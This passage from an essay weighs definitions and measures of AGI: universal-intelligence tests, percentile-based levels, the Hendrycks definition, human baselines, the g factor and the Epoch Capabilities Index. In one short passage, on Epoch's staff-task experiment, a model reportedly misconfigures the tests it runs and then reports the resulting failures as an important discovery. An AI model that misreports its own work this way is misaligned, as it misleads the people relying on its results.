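Hernández-Orallo had been working on related tests since the 1990s. In his C-test, people continued series of letters, such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and he graded each series by a computable variant of K. People's results correlated strongly with their IQ scores. But the test measured only prediction, and specialized programs later did reasonably well on similar questions from IQ tests.

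The test that he and Dowe proposed in 2010 is interactive. They call it an anytime test because the examiner can stop whenever they like and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. It differs from Legg and Hutter's formula in several ways:

- The complexity of an environment is the length of its program plus the logarithm of its longest response time. With logarithms to base 2, a 20-bit program that takes up to 1,024 steps to respond has a complexity of 30. This can be computed, and it penalizes slow environments.
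- The agent's actions must always be able to affect its later rewards, which rules out environments that pay the same regardless.
- Rewards run from −1 to 1, and random behaviour must average zero.
- The test starts with very simple environments and very short time limits. The environments get harder when the agent succeeds and easier when it fails, and the time limits grow.

Adding a clock let an agent act at random until its average reward happened to be positive and then stop. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe closed this loophole by counting fewer of the agent's past rewards the longer it stays idle. The ultimate goal of their anYnt project, according to its web page, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, is a practical way to measure intelligence in apes, humans and machines alike.

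In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) stayed closer to the original formula. They generated random programs in a minimal language with eight basic symbols and used each program as an environment. Short programs turn up more often, so the sampling itself gives them more weight. Most agents were tested on 10,000 samples. In the longest runs, random behaviour scored zero, simple learning algorithms did better, and a practical approximation of AIXI scored highest. Minor changes to the reference machine made little difference. This is encouraging, but they tried only one basic machine, and their evidence that the test worked was that the agents ranked in the expected order.

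That kind of evidence is harder to interpret when people take the test. Legg and Veness report an experiment by a team that included Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, which used small environments with three, six or nine states. Humans did no better than Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of how well each action has worked. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments' simple random structure suited algorithms better than people. They may be right, but the definition of universal intelligence doesn't imply that humans should beat Q-learning, so the result looks wrong only to someone who already believes that people are more intelligent than the algorithm.

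### Choosing the weights

Legg and Veness acknowledge that the choice of reference machine affects how much weight each environment gets. A machine whose language is built around lists favours environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one built around logic favours those that are easy to describe with logical rules. They also consider a much more complicated machine that resembles the real world, so that the weight of each challenge would be close to its actual likelihood.

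Goertzel took a similar approach in 2010. His informal definition of intelligence was already "achieving complex goals in complex environments", as Legg and Hutter quote it. His measure of "pragmatic general intelligence" weights environments and goals by how likely an agent is to meet them, and a second version also gives credit for using less computing power. Together, these versions answer the complaints about irrelevant environments and unlimited computation. But someone still has to specify whose environments and goals to use, since an agent that works in a hospital will meet different ones from an agent that explores the seabed.

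Legg and Hutter hoped that Occam's razor would make such decisions unnecessary. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their appeal to it, with good reason. Occam's razor is advice about which explanation to believe, and it doesn't follow that success in a simple environment is worth more than success in a complicated one. If the weights are meant as probabilities, they should reflect how often agents actually encounter each environment, and if they are meant to express importance, they depend on what somebody values.

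A definition without humans therefore moves the arbitrariness into the weighting. This is some progress, because the weighting is explicit and people can calculate how much a ranking depends on it. A definition based on human tasks also favours some tasks over others, but there is at least a reason for that choice, since people want those tasks done. Chollet kept humans as the reference for his measure, and even Genewein and colleagues, who put universal AI at the end of the scale, describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of humans.

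## What "human-level" means and who counts as the human

Using humans as the standard requires specifying which humans, and under what conditions, but most definitions of AGI don't. So Majumdar's complaint that "the level of a human" has no fixed reference point fairly describes how people use the phrase, but they may just be using it carelessly. Several research teams have tried to be more careful.

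### What the phrase leaves open

The average person can't translate a contract from Portuguese into English, because most people don't know Portuguese. A professional translator can do it well in an afternoon, and the few translators who also trained as lawyers would catch ambiguities that the others miss. Humanity as a whole can translate thousands of languages, far more than any individual can. A machine that produced rough but usable translations from 200 languages would be far better than the average person and worse than the professional, but it would cover more languages than any individual.

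Benjamin Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that beating randomly selected people isn't very interesting, because employers hire specialists for most jobs. This is persuasive when the question is about jobs, but less so when the question is whether a machine has the everyday competence that gets almost any adult through a day in an unfamiliar city. For that question, the average person seems the right comparison.

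A commenter on Todd's article thought that any definition relative to human ability was arbitrary, because people's ability depends on their tools and time. An expert is far better at mathematics with pencil and paper than without them, and better still with software such as Mathematica. A tester could give people and machines the same tools, or give each the tools they would normally use, and the winner might depend on that choice.

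People also disagree about what counts as being able to do something. A gymnast who lands a difficult vault once in ten attempts can do it, in a sense, but nobody would say that of a surgeon with the same success rate. Most AI benchmarks measure the most difficult thing a model can do. Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind launched in November 2026, instead tests whether models get easy questions right every time (Rojas 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). It has 544 prompts in groups of four, and each group tests one thing with different wording, objects or layout. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right every time on only 92.4% (Faisal 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

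When all four answers must be right, a system that gets 98% of single questions right, with its mistakes scattered at random, will succeed only about 92% of the time. People make careless mistakes too, so whether a score like this is below human level depends on how people do under the same rule.

Suppose testers can compare an AI with the average person, a skilled worker, the best expert or all of humanity. Suppose they can also allow or forbid tools, set a short or long time limit, and count the best attempt or every attempt. These choices give "human-level" 32 possible meanings for a single task.

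### Percentiles of skilled adults

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from a Google DeepMind team, makes some of these choices. It rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task, and generality, meaning the range of tasks it can do that well. The team had in mind the levels of driving automation, which let people discuss self-driving cars without arguing about whether a car "really" drives itself.

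| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
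| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The 50th percentile is the score that half of the group falls below. "Skilled adults" means adults who have the relevant skill, so the comparison group for English writing is people who are literate and fluent in English. A 2025 revision renamed level 4, previously "Virtuoso", but the ratings of particular systems still date from 2023.

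The grid helps sort out disagreements about AGI. Morris and colleagues place the definition in OpenAI's charter at about the Exceptional level and Legg's older definition at the Competent level. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that language models already were AGI, were talking about the Emerging level. These people may agree about what the machines can do and disagree only about which level should count as AGI.

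However, the team did not choose the tasks or settle how many of them a system must pass. A Competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile on "most cognitive tasks", but elsewhere the team expects the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. A system that passed 80 tasks out of 100 would meet the first description but perhaps not the second. The share also depends on how someone divides the tasks, since programming could count as one task or twenty.

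Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, prefer to grade generality itself, in five levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that their levels depend on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered, and that they criticize Morris and colleagues for treating generality as all or nothing. The criticism is reasonable, because Morris and colleagues' grid has six levels of performance, including a level 0 for software without AI, but only two columns for breadth, the property that the "G" in AGI stands for.

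A bigger difficulty is that, although the percentile sets a definite threshold for each task, nobody reaches the level of a median skilled adult in most skills. A competent tax lawyer is not usually also a competent radiologist, translator and programmer. If the list of tasks includes much specialist work, a Competent AGI would have a broader range of skills than any human has ever had, although Morris and colleagues say this level best fits many older ideas of AGI.

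Their rule for rejecting a claim of AGI uses a different comparison. They say that to show a system is not an AGI at a given level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. Most people can't read an X-ray, so a system could be worse than skilled adults at radiology without being ruled out. This rule seems closer to what most people have in mind.

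### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) spells out the tasks in much more detail. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its cognitive abilities and how good it is at each. The team includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist long sceptical of claims about AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow abilities such as mentally rotating a shape below those. Most major intelligence tests now follow it. Their list has ten broad abilities, worth 10% each, and a system has to score 100% to be AGI.

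| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
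| Total | 27% | 57% |

These scores describe a jagged profile, with the system above human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find no harder. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, which the team tested with requests such as recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation. They warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explores other ways of combining the scores.

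In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Both models are now old, so the 57% is weak evidence of how close current systems are to the team's standard.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions of AGI on how well they could settle a dispute, gives this one a high mark for specifying the comparison group precisely. "Well-educated adult" is more precise than "human", but Hendrycks and colleagues chose the pass marks themselves, often from existing benchmarks and exams, instead of basing them on the results of a sample of well-educated adults. For common sense, a system must get more than 85% on a set of questions about everyday physical situations and more than 80% on a set about everyday morality. For chemistry, the top grade in Advanced Placement, an American exam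 for secondary-school students, is enough. They note that this grade often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or better of those who take the exam, but people who choose to take an advanced chemistry exam are not a sample of educated adults.

Full marks are also a very demanding standard. The mathematics section includes competition problems and calculus, and the reading and writing section includes proofreading a long document. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered all the areas they test, not merely someone with a college degree. A historian with a doctorate who had forgotten how to integrate would score less than 100% and so fail to match the "well-educated adult". This is odd for a definition that starts from humans as the only existing example of general intelligence.

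Their examples are precise enough for different graders to reach fairly similar scores, but the team expects some disagreement and invites people to publish their own estimates. Such disagreement hardly matters to a researcher who wants to know what a system is bad at, but it matters to someone who needs to know whether the system has passed, because two honest graders may give it 99% and 100%.

### A sample of real people

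In March 2026 another Google DeepMind team that included Morris and Legg proposed measuring people directly. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

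Their procedure has three steps:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check them.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school or the equivalent.
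3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

This is a clear improvement because the human level can now be measured, though choosing the sample still involves judgement. Burnell and colleagues wanted to cover the full range of human ability but excluded children and people with less schooling, because many real tasks need knowledge that people usually acquire through education. This is sensible, but someone interested in how quickly machines learn might prefer to compare them with four-year-olds.

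Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty taken separately, but the half it matches differs from one faculty to the next. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be below the median on all ten, and the same proportion would be above it on all ten. People who are good at one mental test tend to be good at others, so the real proportions would be higher. But even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, each proportion would be only about one in eleven, so most of the sample would not score above the median on all ten.

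The 99th percentile has less of this problem. At most 1% of the sample can beat a system at that level on any one faculty, so at least 90% cannot beat it on any of the ten.

The two frameworks also differ on what counts as part of the system being tested. Models can make up for poor memory by keeping a long record of the conversation in their input, or for unreliable recall by searching the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of breadth. Burnell and colleagues would generally test the whole product, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose its components and users get the whole product anyway. They admit that this is a problem for some tests, since a system that looks up a historical date doesn't show that it remembers the date. At a minimum, they say, people in the comparison group should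 have the same tools.

The profiles in Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* describe hypothetical systems, because good tests did not yet exist for several of the faculties. The paper announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and the winners were due to be announced on 1 June 2026. Until both people and machines have taken such tests, nobody can use the framework to tell which systems are at the human level.

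### How researchers collect human scores

Human baselines are often much less careful than this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports for 101 benchmarks that test models on images. Only 49 had a human baseline. Only one of those stated a time limit for the people taking the test, and only one stated the resolution of their screens. People may score very differently if they glance at a blurred chart for ten seconds than if they study a sharp one for five minutes, and readers of most of these reports couldn't tell which had happened.

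Human-level performance also depends on how researchers combine people's answers. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), which examined claims that language models had overtaken people on tests of understanding, asked researchers to state whether they had averaged individual scores or taken a majority vote. Suppose three people each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are independent. Their average score is 80%, but a majority vote among them is right 89.6% of the time. A model that scores 85% is therefore above human level if researchers use the average, but below it if they use the majority vote.

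Benchmark answer keys sometimes don't match how people answer. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) collected new human answers for a set of common benchmarks that had given each question a single "correct" answer, and found that people often disagreed with the official one. On questions like these, a model can outscore people by learning the answer key, including its mistakes. The paper also found that a surprising number of tests for human-like AI had no human data.

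None of this is hard to fix in principle. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks for the number of people, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, the uncertainty in their scores, and any important differences between the human test and the machine's. Psychologists would routinely expect most of these details. But recruiting skilled people for long tasks is expensive, and becomes more so as the tasks get harder.

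### The claims of September 2026

In September 2026 Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman said of GPT-6 Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Because neither had named a standard, the AGI Society, which runs the conference series on AGI, compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers had proposed.

Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, though the organization behind ARC-AGI-3 warns that a perfect score there would not prove AGI. Its lower scores included 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores don't by themselves show that Astra is below human level, because they measure the percentage of tasks it completed rather than the percentage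 of people it outperformed. If people usually completed 20% of the tasks on AutomationBench, a score of 41.4% could be well above human level.

For two of the older tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. In the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. Astra had not yet been tested directly on some other proposed abilities. A few tests on the Society's list also require a body, such as the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. A language model alone can't pass that test, but Morris and colleagues would not count this failure against the model, because they think physical skills add to generality but aren't necessary for it.

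It was also unclear which AI system people should judge. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But a more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalized and checked it. The Society points out that what several AI systems can do together is not evidence of what one of them can do. By the same reasoning, it would be fairer to compare OpenAI's whole collection of models with a university than with one person.

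Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to a test from a bet he had already made with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about AI at the end of 2027. They chose ten tasks and agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. This is a much better way to argue than announcing that AGI has arrived, because both sides committed to the tasks and a pass mark before they knew the result.

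The tasks require different levels of human ability, however. Almost any adult can follow the plot of a new film, but writing a long program without bugs takes a professional. Three other tasks require books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help. A system has to succeed at one or more of those three to pass eight of the ten, so almost nobody alive could pass. Marcus and Brundage's threshold is definite, but it is much higher than the one Marcus endorsed as a member of Hendrycks's team, which requires no prize-winning work.

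Todd had mixed comparisons in a similar way earlier in 2026, when he argued that the models before Astra were not AGI. He listed some tasks that almost all humans do better, such as managing a project over several days, and others that only human experts do better, such as doing novel research. Failing at either kind is a good reason to deny that a system can do everything people can do. But a system that failed only at the second kind would be at human level for someone who had the average person in mind.

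### Vague or incoherent?

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. "Tall" is vague because there is no exact height at which a man becomes tall, though a man of two metres clearly is and a man of one and a half metres clearly isn't. Nothing could fit an incoherent description, such as "a round square". AGI is vague rather than incoherent. A pocket calculator clearly isn't AGI. A system that always did every cognitive task better than the best human, with the same tools and in less time, clearly would be, under any definition that requires human-level performance on cognitive tasks. The choice among the 32 meanings of "human-level" matters only for systems in between.

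Astra is in between, but much of the argument about it arises because people use "AGI" for different things. Two people who agreed about all of Astra's scores could still disagree about whether it was AGI if one meant the Emerging level and the other meant the Exceptional level. An article in *Nature* has argued that AGI already exists, and it disagrees with Todd partly because the two use the term differently. The term is therefore ambiguous as well as vague, and more testing won't settle the matter until people say what they mean by it.

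The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared progress towards AGI with driving towards the Bay Area. A driver leaving New York can sensibly name the Bay Area as the destination, and can tell whether the car is going the right way, without knowing exactly where the area begins or which city to stop in. Near the end of the trip, the driver needs to name a specific city, because San Francisco and San Jose are about 50 miles apart.

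The comparison is a good answer to the claim that a term without a sharp boundary is meaningless. It also explains why "AGI" caused less trouble in 2005, when every version of it was far away, than in 2026. Someone writing a law or a contract now needs a more precise definition, such as a named set of tasks, a sample of people and a required percentile. Any such definition will be somewhat arbitrary, but so is a voting age of 18, and people can still agree on who is old enough to vote.

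But the comparison works only if the destinations are close together. San Francisco and San Jose are in nearly the same direction from New York, and anyone who reaches one is almost at the other. The meanings of AGI may be much further apart. On Hendrycks and colleagues' test, GPT-5 got the maximum score in mathematics but zero for storing memories, and a system could pass every written exam years before a robot could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. If abilities improve at such different rates, a system could be close to one kind of AGI and still far from another.

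## Whether minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence

People often describe AI as rising from below human intelligence to the human level and then beyond it, which assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that people and machines can have more or less of. Alison Gopnik denies that such a quantity exists. Psychologists have been arguing about the same question since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed the general factor, *g*.

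### How test scores produce g

Spearman based *g* on the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when neither helps predict the other. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), these correlations are overwhelmingly positive across many kinds of test and many populations.

To extract *g*, a psychologist finds the weighted average of test scores that captures the most variation between people. If ten tests were uncorrelated, the best average would capture only 10% of the variation. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, it would capture 55%. With real tests, the figure is usually between 40% and 60%.

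*g* is useful because it predicts how people do at school and at work, and even their health. When psychologists design sets of tests independently, the resulting versions of *g* correlate at more than 0.95. But *g* describes how people differ, so it is hardly affected by abilities that almost every adult has, such as holding a conversation and getting dressed. Yet these abilities are a large part of why people seem more generally intelligent than a chess engine.

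### Gould, Gardner and the psychometricians

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the biologist Stephen Jay Gould accused intelligence researchers of mistaking a statistical summary for a thing in the head. He pointed out that psychologists can explain the same correlations between test scores equally well with one general factor or with several separate ones, such as verbal and spatial ability, so the arithmetic doesn't determine which description is real.

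Psychometricians, who specialize in mental measurement, reply that the separate factors usually correlate with each other, so a general factor reappears one level up. That is why *g* sits above the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. This is a good answer to the suggestion that *g* comes from one arbitrary choice of method, but it doesn't show what causes *g*.

The psychologist Howard Gardner argued in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that people have several distinct intelligences, including musical and interpersonal ability, and that intelligence tests concentrate on language and logic. Part of his evidence was that a brain injury can destroy one ability and spare the rest. Such cases suggest that the mind has separate parts, but the strengths of those parts can still correlate across people, as arm and leg lengths do.

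In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that *g* could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Ten such tests would produce a *g* that accounts for about 55% of the variation in scores, as it does in real tests. According to a more recent theory, mutualism, improving one ability helps improve others. Reading, for instance, enlarges a child's vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

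Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, a statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single cause proposed to explain it. The evidence for the pattern is very strong, but the single cause is still a hypothesis.

Even if *g* had a single cause in humans, it would not put other minds on the same scale. Researchers have found evidence of a general factor in mice, but it ranks mice only against other mice, not against humans. A correlation found in one population may not hold in another. Taller adults tend to be heavier, but that correlation would give a poor estimate of a python's weight from its length. Legg and Hutter's warning about giving IQ tests to machines concerns the same problem.

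### Choosing what to count

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a broader argument against what they call the linear model of intelligence. Like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence by the range of goals and environments in which a system can succeed. But measuring that range requires sorting an enormous number of goals and environments into types and deciding how much each type counts. For example, someone has to decide whether picking up a cup is one task or fifty, and whether it matters more than proving a theorem.

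Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that there is no correct answer to where a system ranks on a single scale of intelligence. A system might score 3.56 on one scale, but another, about equally plausible scale will always give a very different result. Legg and Hutter's measure had the same problem, because changing the reference machine could reverse a ranking.

Some minds can still be ranked. If one system is at least as good as another at everything and better at something, it will never come out behind, whatever the weights. Decathlon organizers, who also have to weigh unlike abilities, use an agreed points table. A different table might sometimes produce a different champion, but an athlete who came last in all ten events could not win under any table. Similarly, GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains, so no weighting of those domains could put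 GPT-4 ahead.

The argument does rule out a single privileged order for systems with different strengths. This matters less in practice if systems that are good at one thing are usually good at the others, because most reasonable weightings would then give similar rankings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Gardner for the view that human intellectual skills correlate poorly, but this is a weak point because human test scores correlate so consistently. Whether abilities also correlate in machines needs separate evidence.

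### Savant systems and jagged profiles

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes today's chatbots as "savant systems", her name for AI with a jagged profile. Schneider points out that a chatbot with all its weaknesses repaired would still not resemble an ordinary person unless someone also made it worse at the things it does best. AI might therefore never pass through a humanlike stage, and anyone waiting for that stage as a warning of superintelligence could get no warning.

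The newest models are still jagged. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes several days' worth of odd jobs that the business professor Ethan Mollick gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model worked out how to control a tiny keyboard with light-up keys, apparently without public instructions, and wrote six games for it. It also rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors in the course, but the first version was "accurate and joyless" and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but it had not noticed any of them itself.

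The research group Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it gave six models tasks from its staff's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards a human employee would have to meet. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement. In one experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important discovery about those models.

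Both examples fit Schneider's description, although the weaknesses have changed. Her examples included chatbots that struggled to count. Mollick says the remaining gaps are no longer mainly simple errors, which makes them harder to describe.

### Averaging an uneven profile

To give an uneven profile of abilities a single score, someone has to choose a way of averaging it, and that choice can matter as much as the weights given to each domain. Suppose one system scores 57 out of 100 in each of ten domains, and another scores 100 in five domains and 14 in the other five. With equal weights, both have an arithmetic mean of 57, but the second system's geometric mean is about 37, while the first's is still 57.

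| | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Score in five domains | 57 | 100 |
| Score in the other five | 57 | 14 |
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 57 |
| Geometric mean | 57 | about 37 |
| Harmonic mean | 57 | about 25 |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, and low scores reduce it more than they reduce the arithmetic mean. The harmonic mean is 10 divided by the sum of 1/score, and low scores reduce it even more. For the uneven system, the harmonic mean is 10 ÷ (5/100 + 5/14), or about 25.

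Which average to use depends on what the system is for. A company that can give a machine five kinds of work and leave the rest to its staff would prefer the uneven system, because it does those five perfectly. For a robot alone on a long space mission, a score of 14 in any essential ability could be fatal, so the even system might be the safer choice. There is no correct way to rank the two systems without specifying such a purpose.

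*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, by Fares Fourati, applies this idea to Hendrycks and colleagues' scores. Fourati argues that strength in one ability should not make up for the near-absence of another. The paper uses a family of averages with an adjustable setting, *p*, which is 1 for the arithmetic mean, 0 for the geometric mean and −1 for the harmonic mean. The final score is the average result over every setting from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58 (a point above Hendrycks and colleagues' total) to 24, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7.

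The lower scores reflect a serious weakness, since neither model could store long-term memories. But their exact values depend on how zeros are handled. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. With that floor, GPT-5 has a geometric mean of 16. A floor of 1% would raise it to about 39, although such a small difference in memory would be unnoticeable in practice.

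Fourati also argues that the new scores are closer to the models' results on difficult reasoning benchmarks. For example, GPT-5 got between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is nearer to its new score of 24 than to its old score of 58. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect a percentage on one set of puzzles to match an average over ten abilities.

### One dimension in language models

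Researchers who treat language models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests keep finding something like *g*. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found a general factor across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one, as did Krakauer. These results are evidence that the abilities of AI systems are related, so an overall score may be less arbitrary than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest.

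| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation captured by one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These figures are higher than the usual 40% to 60% for people. This may be partly because newer models are better at nearly everything, which would produce strong correlations even if the abilities had nothing else in common. Krakauer removed the part of each score that the model's release date could predict, and one dimension still captured 77%. That is a strong result for such a small sample, and it suggests that improvement over time does not fully explain the correlations.

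The result also depends on the models and tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension, the largest, explained only a third of the variation the tests had in common. But it correlated with the other two at about 0.4 and 0.5, so a more general factor could underlie all three, as in the theories of human intelligence.

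Krakauer thinks the general dimension is now weakening. It accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77% among those from the following six months, when companies had begun to specialize. Each group had only seven models, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

He also claims that progress in one ability comes at the expense of another, because the correlations left after he removes the general dimension are mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. That average doesn't support his claim, because it would be about −0.25 even if the abilities never competed. His five benchmarks count about equally towards the general dimension, so a model that does better than expected on some of them has to do worse than expected on others. The correlations that stay positive, between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and between school arithmetic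 and writing code, are more informative. They suggest that models do have some narrower strengths beneath the general one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has turned the general dimension into a scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, as Epoch AI describes it, combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Any one benchmark soon becomes too easy to separate the best models, and nobody runs every model on every test. Epoch solves this with a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

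expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but scores rise more steeply on ARC-AGI. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark results, without using the models' release dates or the amount of computing power that went into them.

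Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its index. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is 24 points above GPT-5, a larger gap than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the scale has no meaningful zero, these scores don't mean that Fable is 16% more capable than GPT-5. Anthropic's version of the index gives the same model 179.4, as Lifland (2026) notes in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, so a model's score also depends on who calculates it.

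*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that a single number can't capture a model's capabilities. The team tried using one because it was the simplest method, and it worked surprisingly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores.

Ho and colleagues also compared the capability estimates with time horizons, which measure how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Newer models generally do better on both measures, so some agreement is almost inevitable. But newer models also generally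 do better on individual benchmarks, and most of those predicted time horizons less well than the estimates did.

The best reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel is that weights matter much less when abilities rise together. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings. If ten benchmarks all correlated with one another at 0.73, an index built from five of them would correlate at about 0.93 with an index built from the other five. Two people could disagree completely about which five to count and still rank most models in nearly the same order.

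Different tests might rank the leading models differently, though. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra came out, its overall score was 166 and Fable 5.1's was 164. Astra set a record of 170 on a version of the index for mathematics, but on the version for software engineering it scored 164 and Fable scored 167. A buyer who cared mainly about software had good reason to ignore the overall ranking.

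The index also doesn't show how close a model is to doing a person's job. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the two highest scores, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither met Epoch's standard for its own employees. The scale ranks language models against each other, much as the general factor in mice ranks mice. Nearly all of these models are general-purpose systems trained on similar text. Adding chess engines and programs that predict protein shapes would weaken the correlations, because each would do very well at one task and fail at almost everything else.

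### Shared ability or shared investment

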